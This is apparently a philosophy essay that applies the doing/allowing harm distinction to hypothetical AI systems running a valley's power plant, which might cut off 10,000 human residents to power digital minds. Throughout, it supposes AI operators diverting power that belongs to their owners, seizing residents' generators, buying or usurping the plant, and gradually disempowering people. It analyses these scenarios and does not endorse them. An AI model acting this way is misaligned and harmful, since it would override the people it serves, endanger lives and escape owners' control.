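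This explains why the AI systems may disconnect someone, but not whom they should disconnect. If they want the most survivors, they should cut off the residents. Triage rules sometimes favour patients who need less of a scarce resource. In the UK survey, 88% to 94% of respondents gave the ventilator to the patient who would need it for less time, since this would free it for others. Digital minds have a similar advantage over the residents because they need less of the shared resource.

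But a rule that always favoured lives that need less of the resource would disconnect every resident before any digital mind. The Task Force refused to let all the losses fall on disabled people, even if more patients would have survived. Its refusal may have led to few additional deaths, though, because hospitals might not have been able to use the machines from chronic care facilities. Sparing the residents here would mean losing far more lives.

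A lottery would avoid sacrificing either group as a whole. If every resident and every digital mind had a two-in-three chance of keeping power, about 3,333 residents and 66,667 digital minds would lose it. New York's rules use a lottery only between patients with similar prospects. The lottery here will seem wasteful to someone who thinks the number of survivors should decide, but not to someone who thinks each individual deserves an equal chance.

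The valley would also need to agree on its rules before the shortage and choose an allocator without a stake in the result. The Task Force kept the patient's doctor out of the decision and asked anyone with a conflict of interest to step aside. An AI system would have such a conflict if it were one of the 200,000 minds or earned money from running them.

### Taking power to create new minds

Now suppose the plant still produces 30 MW, and the AI systems cut off the residents to create 100,000 more digital minds. The command to the grid may be the same as in the shortage, and whether it kills the residents or lets them die doesn't depend on who gets their power. But the justification is very different, because nobody would lose anything if the AI systems left the residents connected.

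This is like taking John off his ventilator when nobody is waiting for it. Cameron's group considers a case in which doctors refuse to ventilate a patient because they fear a shortage in the coming days, and finds the refusal hard to justify when the shortage is uncertain. Even in that case, the future patients will fall ill whatever the doctors do, whereas the planned minds will need power only if someone creates them.

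The equivalence thesis doesn't help the AI systems either. Under it, they may cut off the residents only if they could have refused to connect the residents in the first place, in order to leave room for minds that didn't exist. Someone who thinks that creating a happy life is as good as saving one might accept that refusal, but most people would not.

The AI systems could try to get round the problem by creating the minds first. If they started 100,000 minds on a temporary surplus, knowing it would soon end, lives would be at stake on both sides when the surplus ended. The new minds' interests would count, but the AI systems would have caused the shortage. The Task Force wanted hospitals to cancel elective surgery and take other steps before rationing ventilators. A similar rule in the valley could forbid anyone to create a mind without a secure power supply.

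### If digital minds can be paused

The example so far has assumed that a digital mind that loses power is gone for good. But if the AI systems can store a mind's state and later restart it exactly where it stopped, losing power need not be like dying. In the shortage, the AI systems could pause 100,000 minds until the plant was repaired, and nobody would die. The minds could even take turns going without power for a month, which residents would not survive. If 200,000 minds each ran half the time, they would need an average of 10 MW.

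Because digital minds can be paused and restarted, there is a strong reason to disconnect them first, much as hospitals postpone operations that can wait. This applies even though the minds outnumber the residents, because each mind would lose time while each resident would die. Pausing could still harm a mind, which might miss events it cared about or wake to find that its friends had moved on. It is also disputed whether a restarted program would be the same individual or only a successor with the same memories.

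A permanent pause takes away as much as death does. The paused minds would depend on someone deciding to restart them, perhaps many years later, so a fair rule would have to reserve power for them or set a date for restarting them. If the plant never recovered, they could still take turns with the others, or wait for power to become available as residents died of old age.

Restarting paused minds is therefore a better reason to want the residents' power than creating new ones, since paused minds already have lives to resume. But it is a weak reason to take that power now if the paused minds can wait safely. Erasing a stored mind, unlike leaving it paused, would be hard to describe as merely withholding electricity, because the stored copy needs hardly any power and is the nearest thing the mind has to a body.

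## Who the provider is when machines run the economy

When a doctor moves a ventilator under her hospital's rules, the hospital is ending its own aid through her. It is less clear who provides the valley's power. AI systems run the plant, but people may own it or have built or paid for it. This matters because, under McMahan's test, only the agent who provided the aid can count as letting someone die by withdrawing it. If the AI systems are the provider and stop supplying the houses, they let the residents die. If someone else is the provider, the AI systems may be more like the enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net.

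### Three ways to identify the provider

The simplest answer is that the provider of a resource is whoever supplies it. The AI systems keep the generators running, so by this criterion they provide the residents' power no matter who owns the plant.

Two of McMahan's own cases count against the view that doing the work makes someone the provider. In one, a second firefighter moves the net that the first put down, and McMahan thinks the second firefighter still only lets the jumper die, because the two work as a team. In the other, Impoverished Village, an accountant supplies the aid with his client's money. Woollard points out that the client has done nothing to set up the payment, and that we can count him as the provider only because the money is his. On the view that doing the work is what matters, the client would be an outsider interfering with his accountant's aid, and he would kill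 the villagers by phoning to stop the payment.

Perhaps, then, the provider is whoever owns the resources. This fits Impoverished Village but not quite the firefighters, who presumably don't own the net. They are allowed to move it because they act for the fire service. Suppose the first firefighter took the net away so that his children could play on it. Although he put it there himself, he would no longer be acting for the fire service, and he would seem to kill the jumper just as the enemy does.

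These cases suggest that aid comes from whoever owns the resources it uses, and that other people can withdraw it only while they act on the owner's behalf. Most helpers use their own strength or money, so we rarely need to ask separately who does the work, who owns the resources and for whom the helper acts. A swimmer who hauls a drowning man towards the shore, for example, uses his own body and acts for himself. But AI systems could run an entire economy without owning any of it.

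In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu object that someone who removes aid does the same thing whether or not the provider authorised him. They compare him to a woman who doesn't feed a baby. She does the same thing whether or not she is its mother, though it is worse if she is. In their view, authority likewise affects only whether removing the aid is permissible.

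An authorised operator and an intruder can do different things even when they send the valley's grid exactly the same command, just as two people can lift a coat off a peg with the same movements when only one of them is taking someone else's coat. The objection that the commands are identical is more of a problem for McMahan, who wanted a morally neutral test, than for Woollard.

### Running a plant for its owners

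Suppose the residents own the plant and AI systems manage it for them. The AI systems decide that the residents' 10 MW would do more good running 100,000 new digital minds, and redirect it. The AI systems had been supplying the electricity, but it belonged to the residents. They are like an accountant who has been paying a client's grocery bills with the client's money and starts spending that money on a cause he thinks is better. If the client starves, the accountant can't say that he merely stopped supporting the client.

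The law of trusts covers a similar arrangement, in which one person manages property for the benefit of another. In English law and the systems derived from it, the trustee usually holds the legal title, so the house or bank account is in his name. But neither that title nor his control of the property makes it his own to give away. He is not allowed to spend the money on himself or on a worthier cause. If he goes bankrupt, his creditors can't take the trust property, and if he gives it away, the beneficiaries can generally recover it from the recipient.

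There is also a moral reason to treat stewards differently from donors. On Woollard's account, people may withdraw aid because otherwise their resources would be at other people's disposal. A steward who has to keep supplying the owners loses only his own time and effort.

The AI systems could perhaps stop managing the plant. If nobody else could run it, the residents would die, but the AI systems would have stopped helping them and taken nothing. But a trustee who resigns normally has to stay until someone else can take over. In any case, an idle plant would produce no power for digital minds, so to get the 10 MW, the AI systems would have to keep running it and take its output from the residents.

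Suppose a distant company owns the plant. If it orders the AI systems to stop supplying the houses, they act on the company's behalf, like a doctor who disconnects a patient at the provider's request. The company lets the residents die, perhaps wrongfully and in breach of contract. But if the AI systems cut off the houses against the company's wishes, they do harm on Woollard's account, just as they would if they diverted power that a charity had set aside for the houses.

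Many cases would fall between these two. The company might have told the AI systems to increase revenue without considering that they might do it by cutting off the houses. In the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, an agent's authority depends largely on what it could reasonably believe its principal wants. An AI system that knew the company would be horrified couldn't claim to be acting for it just because nobody had forbidden the plan.

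If a public body owns the plant, the AI systems are more like officials. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* argues that officials act on behalf of the government, or perhaps of all the citizens, and that the distinction between doing and allowing harm still applies to them. A police officer on duty may not run over one person to reach five who are drowning. When a public executioner puts someone to death, the state has killed that person. An AI system with official authority could therefore withdraw the state's aid by ending deliveries, or kill on the state's behalf by seizing the residents' own generators.

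Some legal theorists, including Cass Sunstein and Stephen Holmes, think the distinction between doing harm and failing to aid doesn't hold for states, because a state has to act and spend money even to avoid harming people. Keeping innocent people out of prison, for example, requires rules, monitors and enforcement. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* replies that a driver heading for a pedestrian may also have to act to avoid killing him, and that the driver still kills him if he doesn't act. Similarly, a state might have to pay for constant audits to stop its AI operator from seizing generators. If the state skipped the audits and the operator seized the generators, the cost of the audits wouldn't make the seizure a failure to provide aid.

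The same paper considers whether states' special responsibilities to their citizens prevent them from relying on the distinction. It argues that these responsibilities strengthen both the duty to help citizens and the duty not to harm them, so the relative weight of the two shouldn't change. The valley's public body would have more reason than a private company to keep supplying the residents, but this wouldn't make ending the supply a killing.

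Public ownership also depends on who counts as the public. If the 200,000 digital minds are citizens, they outnumber the residents twenty to one and could vote to end the supply. An AI system that carried out the vote would be acting for the public body, but the residents are part of that body and so own some of the plant. An equal share of the plant's power wouldn't keep them alive, so their claim to the rest of the kilowatt would need some other basis, such as a legal right to enough power to live on.

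### Doing and allowing by machines

In the fourth version, the AI systems own the plant. They do the supplying, use their own resources and act on their own behalf, so they are the provider by all three criteria. If they end deliveries, that counts as letting the residents die. This assumes that a machine can be free to withhold its resources as a person can.

In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Woollard casts doubt on this assumption by asking how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to driverless cars. She defends the doctrine partly because it protects victims from harm and partly because it protects agents from having to use what belongs to them for other people. The victims of a driverless car are usually human and still need the same protection, but the car may have no claim to protection as an agent.

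Some philosophers deny that a machine can do harm in the relevant sense. Brian Talbot and his co-authors argue that autonomous machines aren't agents, because acting for a reason requires consciousness, and that they are closer to natural disasters. On this view, an unconscious system that cut off the valley would be like a storm that brought down the power line, though people could still be responsible for building it. Woollard replies with the example of a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital when it comes to a pedestrian trapped in a narrow road. The car must stop, even though the passenger will die, and the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm. She thinks we could reasonably decide to treat such machines as agents even if they aren't.

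A machine's permission to allow harm is much weaker. In an example from Geoff Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a driverless car could save the crowd by hitting him. Keeling says requiring this would be too demanding. Woollard sets aside whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible, and asks who the requirement would be too demanding for if the car is empty. She finds it plausible, as Christian List argues, that machines without consciousness can have only derivative rights, which depend on the interests of beings who matter in themselves. Nobody's body is at stake in an empty car, and she thinks our permission to withhold other resources is weaker and depends more on convention. A society could make minimising deaths a condition of allowing driverless cars on its roads.

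The valley could likewise let AI systems own the plant on the condition that they keep the houses supplied. If the systems had no experiences or interests, it would be hard to say whom this condition burdened, and Kamm's point about agents without a personal point of view would apply. When an unconscious system ends deliveries, we might call it letting die, but the case would lack much of what usually makes letting die easier to justify.

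A plant that already hosts digital minds resembles a driverless car with passengers rather than an empty one. Woollard says that when a driverless car puts itself in danger to save others, its passengers don't sacrifice themselves, because someone else's decision puts them at risk. Their protection comes more from a constraint against harming them than from a permission to allow harm. Existing digital minds in the plant's computers could likewise object to losing power for the residents' sake, even if they owned nothing. The 100,000 minds that a diversion would create don't exist yet, so they are not like the passengers.

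### Designers and users

People might also do harm through the AI systems. On Quinn's view, someone who deliberately leaves his own machine running because he wants what it will bring about counts as doing the harm. Woollard doubts that control and intention are what matter. If you see a log rolling towards your enemy and leave it because you want him hurt, you only allow the harm, even though you have both control and intention. If your car skids towards a pedestrian and you are too frightened to swerve, you do the harm without intending it, because people treat a car as an extension of its driver.

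If people came to see operators as they now see drivers, one of the earlier verdicts on the valley would change. The operator who is too busy with a fire to stop the scheduling program might then count as killing the residents. Woollard thinks nobody yet has quite the same relation to an autonomous machine as a driver has to a car, and that we may need new conventions to decide who counts as doing what the machine does.

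Sven Nyholm suggests treating a machine as a subordinate in a team if people can still adjust its settings and switch it off. This would extend McMahan's idea of a team to AI systems, but only while someone can actually overrule them. If the plant's owners could no longer overrule the AI systems, it would be odd to say that the systems worked under them.

A designer may learn what his system is going to do only after he has built it. Nathan Hanna discusses someone who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person who will drink from it. If she doesn't warn him, she allows her earlier act to become a killing, but her silence isn't a separate killing. Hanna thinks she should give the warning even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. Similarly, a designer who learns that his system is about to seize the residents' generators would have a stronger duty to stop it than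 a bystander would, at least if he was at fault in building it.

### When the plant changes hands

Suppose the company replaces its AI system with a newer one, which cuts off the houses on its first day. The new system has never supplied anyone, but the company is still the provider because it owns the plant, just as a business still owns its money after hiring a new accountant. What matters is whether the new system was following the company's instructions.

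Selling the plant is different, because the role of provider seems to pass with ownership, even to someone who has never helped anyone. If a man inherits the bank account whose interest feeds the village and then stops the payments, he seems to be in the same position as his father would have been. But this creates a loophole, because the enemy in Burning Building could buy the net while the jumper was in the air and then remove it as its owner. Hardly anyone would accept that he had only let the jumper die.

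One reply is that a buyer doesn't always get everything the seller had. A house sold with tenants in it usually comes with their lease, and a net already spread beneath someone might likewise come with that person's claim to its use. But that claim would seem to bind the firefighter too, so it is unclear why he could move the net freely before he passed it on. Perhaps we should judge the purchase and the removal together, as a single plan to take away someone else's protection. An AI system that bought the plant in order to cut off the houses would then kill the residents, while one that bought it in good faith and later ran short of money might only let them die.

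An AI system that seizes the power plant is a clearer case. If supplying the electricity made it the provider, it could run the plant for a year and then cut off the residents, and this would count as withdrawing aid rather than killing them, so stealing the plant would have improved its moral position. If ownership determines who the provider is, the electricity still belongs to the plant's previous owners, and sending it elsewhere takes more from them. Similarly, in trust law, someone who acts as a trustee without being appointed can acquire a trustee's duties. The AI might therefore have a provider's duty to keep supplying the houses without being free to stop, as a provider would be.

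The owners might recover the plant after the usurper had already used the stolen power to create 100,000 minds. In McMahan's Theft case, a man needs an operation to avoid disfigurement and steals a wallet to pay for it. The wallet's owner chases him and takes it back. Woollard says the owner merely allows the disfigurement. By the same reasoning, the plant's owners would merely be allowing the new minds to die if they took back the power. Unlike the thief, the minds would have done nothing wrong. That gives the owners a stronger reason to pause them safely or find them another supply, but the power would still belong to the owners.

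### Whether AI systems should own property

Whether the fourth version could occur depends partly on the law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a halfway arrangement, the "A-corp", mainly to identify which AI system is responsible for an action. An A-corp is a company that can own property, make contracts and be sued. AI systems run it, but identifiable humans must own it. It acts only through a secure digital certificate, which its owner gives to an AI manager. The manager can pass limited permissions to other systems.

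The case for A-corps is practical and doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious. An AI system needs money, energy and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the threat of losing them gives it a reason to obey the law. Arbel and his co-authors expect A-corps that guard their resources badly to fail, and those whose AI managers share a coherent set of goals to survive. They add that morally relevant mental states, if AI systems had them, would be a separate reason to treat them as legal persons. That reason would be strong in the valley, because legal personhood could let the 200,000 digital minds own the power they run on.

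The certificate could help show whether a command to cut off the valley came from the plant's owner or an intruder, but not whether a manager was acting for the human owners. Arbel and colleagues warn that a manager with the wrong goals could spend an A-corp's resources on its own projects. They also expect successful A-corps to pursue goals that generally match those of their senior AI managers. The humans might then legally own a plant that nobody ran on their behalf, which would make it hard to say whether a diversion was the company's decision or a theft from its shareholders.

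The threat of lawsuits also protects the residents better against having their property taken than against having aid withdrawn. An A-corp that seized their generators could expect to pay damages. But the common law generally imposes no duty to rescue strangers, so an A-corp that stopped supplying power when its contract ended might owe nothing, even if everyone in the valley died.

The main argument against property rights for AI systems is the worry about gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. AI systems might buy land or a power plant fairly, but each purchase would also give them part of what people live on, which they could later withdraw without killing anyone. Arbel and his co-authors list both this worry and the danger of an AI oligarchy as objections to A-corps. Human ownership of every A-corp would slow this transfer only if the owners kept real control.

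A legislature could allow AI ownership on conditions that protect the residents. Land often changes hands subject to a neighbour's right of way, which the new owner can't cancel. Similarly, if AI systems could acquire the valley's plant only by accepting the residents' permanent right to 10 MW, they would never be entitled to withdraw that share of the output. On Woollard's account, diverting it would be doing harm, whoever owned the turbines.

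## Withdrawing support from people who have come to depend on it

A permanent right to 10 MW would protect the residents, but suppose they have none. They used to grow their own food and run their own generators. Then the AI systems offered them cheap power and told them they could count on it, so they stopped farming and sold the generators for scrap. Rebuilding would take three years. If the operator now sends the 10 MW to digital minds, the residents will die long before they can supply themselves again.

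McMahan's test implies that the operator lets the residents die, because it provided the power and had to keep generating it. Woollard's account implies the same if the power belonged to the operator, since the residents' long use alone wouldn't have made it theirs. Both accounts would imply this even if the valley had never been able to support itself. But these residents seem to have a further complaint, because they would have been safe if the operator had left them alone.

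### Letting oneself do harm

Perhaps making people dependent and then cutting them off is a single harmful course of action. The nearest case in the literature is Hanna's poisoner, who has poisoned a teapot and lets herself do harm if she doesn't warn the person who will drink from it.

In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh describes two judgements that are hard to reconcile about someone who has poisoned another person's tea. If she can either warn her victim or save two drowning strangers, it seems that she should warn her victim, which suggests that letting oneself do harm is worse than merely allowing harm. But suppose two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over someone trapped on the road. It seems that she may not do that, which suggests that failing to warn the two is not as bad as killing them, since otherwise she would be choosing between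 killing one person and killing two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2025), Hanna argues that promising explanations of why letting oneself do harm is worse than merely allowing harm seem to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, and that promising explanations of why it is less bad than doing harm seem to imply that it is no worse than merely allowing harm.

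Unruh's solution is that the poisoner's silence counts as allowing harm, but that we have special obligations to people we have wronged. These obligations require the poisoner to save her own victim before strangers, but don't permit her to kill someone else to do it. If the operator wronged the residents by making them dependent, it should therefore keep supplying them even when another group needs the power just as badly, but it may not seize a neighbouring town's generators to do so. Unruh's example has two strangers and one victim, though, so it is less clear that the operator should favour the residents over ten times as many existing digital minds.

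The comparison with the teapot is also imperfect. Poisoned tea will kill someone unless somebody intervenes, whereas having no generators is harmless while the power stays on. A closer comparison might be a mountain guide who persuades a climber to leave his oxygen behind by promising to carry enough for both of them. Near the summit, she gives him none, and he dies. She never took his oxygen, and the bottles she carried were her own. But if she planned this from the start, she seems to have killed him. If she meant to share but gave the oxygen to two other climbers who would have died without it, it seems more natural to say that she let him die, although he would still have a complaint against her that a stranger she failed to help would not.

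The operator's plans matter in the same way. If it offered cheap power so that the residents would scrap their generators and it could later be rid of them, the whole scheme looks like killing. If it only foresaw that they would come to depend on it, the case for calling the cut-off killing is weaker. That case is strongest if the operator wrecked the generators itself, because the cut-off then completes an earlier attack, as when McMahan's poisoner switches off the machine that was keeping his victim alive. If the residents scrapped the generators against the operator's advice, the operator did very little to create their need.

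An operator that gave its assurance in good faith may still have special obligations. Unruh imagines that the poisoner put arsenic in the tea, mistaking it for sugar because one of her victims had mislabelled the jar. She did nothing blameworthy, but once she finds out, it still seems she should save the people who will drink the tea before saving strangers. If the obligation belonged to the company, replacing the AI system that gave the assurance wouldn't end it. In another of Unruh's examples, a city council bought faulty railway switches years ago and now fails to replace them. The council lets itself do harm, while an interest group that could have pressured it only allows harm.

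Hanna objects that a duty to make up for past wrongs can't explain our duty to avoid future ones. A man who will become violent in his sleep unless he buys an expensive drug should buy it, even if donating the money would prevent more harm. Yet he hasn't wronged anyone. Unruh replies that we can also have obligations to people we will foreseeably wrong. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before he starts drinking, even if the fare could have saved a life elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an operator that expects to want its power back should take precautions before anyone depends on it, for example by paying the residents to keep their generators working.

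Persson doubts that any of this should matter so much. He finds it somewhat self-indulgent to care more about the wrongs we do ourselves than about equally serious wrongs done by others. This is a fair objection to an operator that mainly wants to avoid doing wrong itself. But the residents, unlike a group whose power failed for some other reason, can say that they have no other supply because of the operator's assurance.

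### Assurance and reliance

The residents could also complain that the operator broke its word. T. M. Scanlon's account of promises, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is based on the expectations we lead others to form, and two of his principles apply here. Under the first, if you intentionally or negligently lead someone to expect that you will do something, and have good reason to think he will suffer a significant loss if you don't, you must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, such as doing what he expects, warning him in time or compensating him. The second is stricter and applies when you deliberately give someone an assurance that you know he wants. You must then do what you said, not just warn him that you won't, unless he releases you or you have some special justification.

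An operator that told the residents they could count on the power falls under the stricter principle. If it said nothing but watched them scrap their generators, knowing what they assumed, it might satisfy the weaker principle by giving them enough time to rebuild, but compensation would not help any who die. In both cases, what the residents could reasonably expect is debatable, since few people would take "you can count on us" to mean for ever.

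Breaking a promise to keep someone alive is not obviously killing them, as the case of the paid lifeguard suggested. On Scanlon's principles, cutting off support may therefore be letting someone die, and wrong because of the assurance they were given. Reliance may matter for another reason if we follow Barry and Øverland and call the cut-off enabling harm. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is not morally equivalent to allowing it, partly because people sometimes act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. Removing the obstacle is then harder to justify than failing to provide one.

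Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, treats reliance similarly. American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue, but someone who undertakes to protect another person can be liable for carelessly failing to do so if that person relied on the protection. A rescuer who takes charge of a helpless person may also be liable for stopping if this leaves the person worse off than when she stepped in. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway had voluntarily stationed a watchman at a level crossing. He failed to warn a truck of an approaching train, and a passenger who knew about the watchman was injured. The court held that the railway owed a duty to travellers it had led to rely on him. It would probably have owed no such duty to a traveller who didn't know about him.

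A better-known case about a utility went the other way. In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted to supply a city's fire hydrants, but the pressure was too low during a fire and a warehouse burned down. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the company had only denied the warehouse's owner a benefit, and he worried that the opposite ruling would make it liable to almost everyone in the city. But he accepted that a person can go so far in helping that stopping would actively cause an injury. The valley's residents have a better argument than the warehouse's owner, because he had not given up his own water supply in response to anything the company told him.

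Strict rules about reliance could discourage people from helping at all. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that if cancelling a donation counts as doing harm, people should be careful about setting up automatic payments, because cancelling them would be more serious than starting them. An operator that hesitated to connect the valley for this reason could say at the start that the supply would last ten years, much as a hospital can offer ventilation as a time-limited trial. Residents would then have good reason to keep their generators.

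### Responsibility for another's need

The operator could reply that it is only refusing further aid. In Thomson's example, an unconscious violinist will die unless he stays connected to your kidneys. She argued that his need doesn't give him a right to use them, so you may disconnect yourself. By the same reasoning, the residents' need gives them no right to the operator's power.

In Thomson's story, however, music lovers have kidnapped you, whereas the operator chose to supply the valley. Thomson didn't think that a voluntary act which leads to someone's presence always gives him a right to stay, since you may throw out a burglar who climbs in through a window you opened. But she also held that parents who take a baby home have assumed responsibility for it, and can't withdraw support at the cost of its life just because they now find it hard to provide. An operator that took over the valley's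 whole food and power supply seems closer to the parents than to the person who opened the window, at least if it knew what it was taking on.

Harry Silverstein objected to the idea that causing someone's need always creates a duty to meet it. He imagined a doctor who once saved the violinist's life with the only drug available, although she knew it would damage his kidneys years later. He now needs to use her kidneys. Silverstein didn't think she had to offer them, because without the drug the violinist would have died years ago and would need nothing now. David Boonin developed this into a distinction between being responsible for someone's existence and being responsible for his neediness, given that he exists. The doctor is responsible only for the violinist's being alive. If she could have used another drug that would have cured him completely, she would also be responsible for his neediness.

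This makes the residents' past very important in the valley case. If they were already starving when the operator arrived, the operator is like the doctor with only one drug. Its power has given them extra years, and ending the supply leaves them no worse off than if the operator had never come. If they were feeding themselves, they could have lived without needing the operator, and it shares responsibility for their current need. McMahan's definition of letting die requires that the agent not be responsible for the risk of death. If sharing responsibility for the residents' need violates that condition, even McMahan's account may not classify the cut-off as letting die.

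Children born after the valley gave up its generators complicate this. Suppose they make up 2,000 of the 10,000 residents. Some would have been born anyway and grown up in a valley that could feed them, so they have the same complaint as the adults. Others exist only because cheap power made it easier for their parents to have large families. On Boonin's distinction, the operator may be responsible for these children's existence but not for their neediness, so they would have a weaker claim than their grandparents. It would be very odd to distinguish between schoolchildren on this basis when all of them are freezing.

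It seems better to say that the assurance covered every child. A babysitter who promises to feed a baby has a duty to feed it even though the baby expects nothing from her. The residents likewise relied on the operator for their children's sake as well as their own. No child agreed to scrap the generators, so if the adults scrapped them against the operator's advice, their carelessness is no reason to give the children's interests less weight.

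Owning the power would not by itself justify the operator in cutting it off. The violinist uses your kidneys, and you are stuck beside him. Supplying the valley takes a third of the plant's output, which may be a heavy burden for the operator but does not intrude on anyone's body. Thomson's argument is therefore weaker here even before we consider how the residents came to need the power.

### How much notice is enough

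The residents need three years to rebuild, so stopping without notice would kill or let die all 10,000 of them. With five years' notice, they could replace the whole supply with two years to spare. With one year's notice, if new generators came into use at a steady rate, a third of the power would be ready when the deliveries stopped. That would be enough for about 3,333 people, and the other 6,667 would die.

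Giving adequate notice would burden the digital minds less than supplying the full 10 MW for three years, because the operator could reduce deliveries as the new generators started up. On average it would supply 5 MW, leaving the other 5 MW to run 50,000 additional minds. The minds still waiting would lose only time if the operator could pause them safely, and nothing if they didn't exist yet.

Proper notice removes most of the residents' complaint about reliance. They are back where they were before the operator came, apart from the cost of rebuilding, which the operator might owe them if it had assured them of a permanent supply. After that, refusing to continue really would be refusing further aid. But a warning is useful only to people who can act on it. If the operator controls all the copper in the valley and won't sell any, the residents can't rebuild and will die even with five years'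 notice.

Adults who ignored a five-year warning would have much less reason to blame the operator. Their children could still say they had no part in that decision. The operator might therefore have to offer the children power or a home elsewhere, even after its duty to the adults had ended.

### The 2025 cuts to American foreign aid

In 2025, the United States withdrew a very large amount of aid that people had come to depend on. The Trump administration suspended most foreign aid on 20 January, and on 10 March it announced that it would end 83% of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). According to Michigan Public's *Study* (2025), the administration argued that the agency had misspent billions and had "little to show since the end of the Cold War."

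*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti et al., 2025, *The Lancet*) projected that cuts to USAID funding could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including about 4.5 million among children under five. The uncertainty interval for the total is about 8.5 million to 19.7 million. The researchers compared death rates in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 with USAID spending per person, adjusting for income, sanitation, health spending and other factors. The highest level of funding was associated with 15% lower mortality overall and 32% lower mortality among young children. They then used these estimates to simulate deaths with funding at its 2023 level and with the cuts.

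The projection assumes an 83% cut in 2025 and no USAID funding from 2026 to 2030. About 12.3 million of the 14 million deaths fall in those later years, so the total would be lower if some of the money continued. Asterisk, a magazine that commissioned its own forecasts, noted that the government reinstated some funding after an outcry. Cavalcanti and colleagues acknowledge that their design strongly supports a causal effect but doesn't prove one. They found no significant association between USAID funding and deaths from injuries, which is reassuring because the aid shouldn't have affected those deaths much.

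Critics focus on the study's estimate that USAID prevented 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. In The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*, a professor named Brown objects that this credits one agency with the entire worldwide fall in mortality and another 13 million lives. Kobe Yank-Jacobs replied in *The Argument* that because the world's population had aged, more people would have died without any progress, so the total number of lives saved must be larger than Brown's comparison implies. Reason (2026) accepts that ageing raises the number of lives that could have been saved but denies that this makes the estimate credible. Aid could have prevented more deaths than the fall in mortality reflects, since epidemics such as HIV could have raised death rates without it. Even so, an estimate this large for a single donor is hard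 to believe, and any exaggeration would carry over into the projection, which uses the same estimated effects.

Other estimates suggest the toll could still be in the millions. The Center for Global Development estimated that American aid saved between 2.3 million and 5.6 million lives a year, with 3.3 million as its preferred figure. These numbers count everyone saved with American money, including people whom others might have saved if the United States had not. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* used disease models to project 4.1 million additional AIDS-related deaths (range 1.6 million to 6.6 million) from 2025 to 2030 if all American funding stopped and nobody replaced it.

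Later studies have also relied on models rather than counts of actual deaths. *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths* (Collins, 2026) describes a follow-up in *The Lancet Global Health* that covers aid from all donors. The follow-up projects 22.6 million additional deaths by 2030 under severe cuts and 9.4 million under milder ones. *Aid cut, lives lost* estimates that maternal deaths among women in need in six West and Central African countries rose from about 2,900 to nearly 3,900 in 2025. Brooke Nichols, a health economist at Boston University, kept a running estimate that had reached 332,553 deaths by 26 June 2025, according to *BU researcher warns of 367,000 deaths from halted USAID programs*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed such claims before Congress.

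Cavalcanti and colleagues call the crisis the result of "a conscious and avoidable policy choice". That doesn't settle whether the government killed people or let them die, because either can be a choice. On McMahan's test, stopping future payments lets people die, because the United States provided the aid and the aid depended on its continued payments. The same is true on Woollard's account if the money still belonged to the government. But ordering clinics to return medicine they already owned would probably count, on both accounts, as killing patients who died without it.

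Most people who depended on this aid also had no supply of their own to give up, unlike residents who had scrapped working generators. Many HIV patients, for example, could never have afforded treatment without help. They are more like people who were already starving when the operator arrived. The complaint about induced dependence is stronger where a government stopped building its own clinics because American ones were open.

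It is also unclear how much the United States had assured anyone. Cavalcanti and colleagues say that USAID's funding depended on political negotiations, which made it hard to guarantee in the long term. Recipients could hardly have expected the funding to last forever, but they could reasonably have expected more warning. Humanitarian organisations complained that they had neither adequate notice nor a plan for a phased transition, and health programmes had little time to find other money. Under Scanlon's weaker principle, giving so little warning was wrong even if the United States was free to stop giving eventually. The Lancet projection compares continued funding with an abrupt cut, so we can't use it to work out how many of the 14 million would have lived if the government had given five years' notice.

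## Letting infrastructure decay and taking it apart

If an operator stops repairing the pumps, residents could lose their water and die of thirst even though nobody switched anything off. Kulveit and colleagues think such neglect could come gradually and unevenly, with necessities first becoming more expensive and some later becoming unobtainable.

Suppose the valley's drinking water comes from deep wells. The residents bought the electric pumps and a store of spare parts, and they own both. The operator owns the grid that powers the pumps, and its machines service each pump once a month. Without service, the pumps would start to fail after six months, and the last would stop within a year. The operator could end the water supply in five ways:

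- It ends the repairs, and nobody else can do them.
- It ends the repairs and keeps out mechanics from a neighbouring town who offer to take over.
- It takes the spare parts for its own machines, and nobody can replace them.
- It converts the grid to a type of current that suits its computers but won't run the pumps.
- It dismantles the pumps.

In each case all 10,000 residents die and their 10 MW goes to digital minds. Foot, Quinn, McMahan and Woollard don't discuss such pumps, so these verdicts come from applying their accounts:

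| What the operator does | Foot | Quinn | McMahan | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends repairs | Allowing | Allowing | Letting die | Allowing |
| Ends repairs and keeps others out | Allowing, by enabling | Doing if it turns the mechanics away, allowing if it only leaves a gate locked | Killing | Doing |
| Takes the spare parts | Allowing, by enabling | Doing | Killing | Doing |
| Converts the grid | Allowing, by enabling | Probably doing | Letting die | Allowing |
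| Dismantles the pumps | Allowing, by enabling | Doing | Killing | Doing |

All four accounts agree about ending repairs, even though the pumps still work perfectly when the repairs stop. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard imagines a rescuer who drives past a man trapped on a hillside, knowing that a boulder will crush him. She thinks the rescuer merely allows the man's death, even if the boulder starts rolling several hours later.

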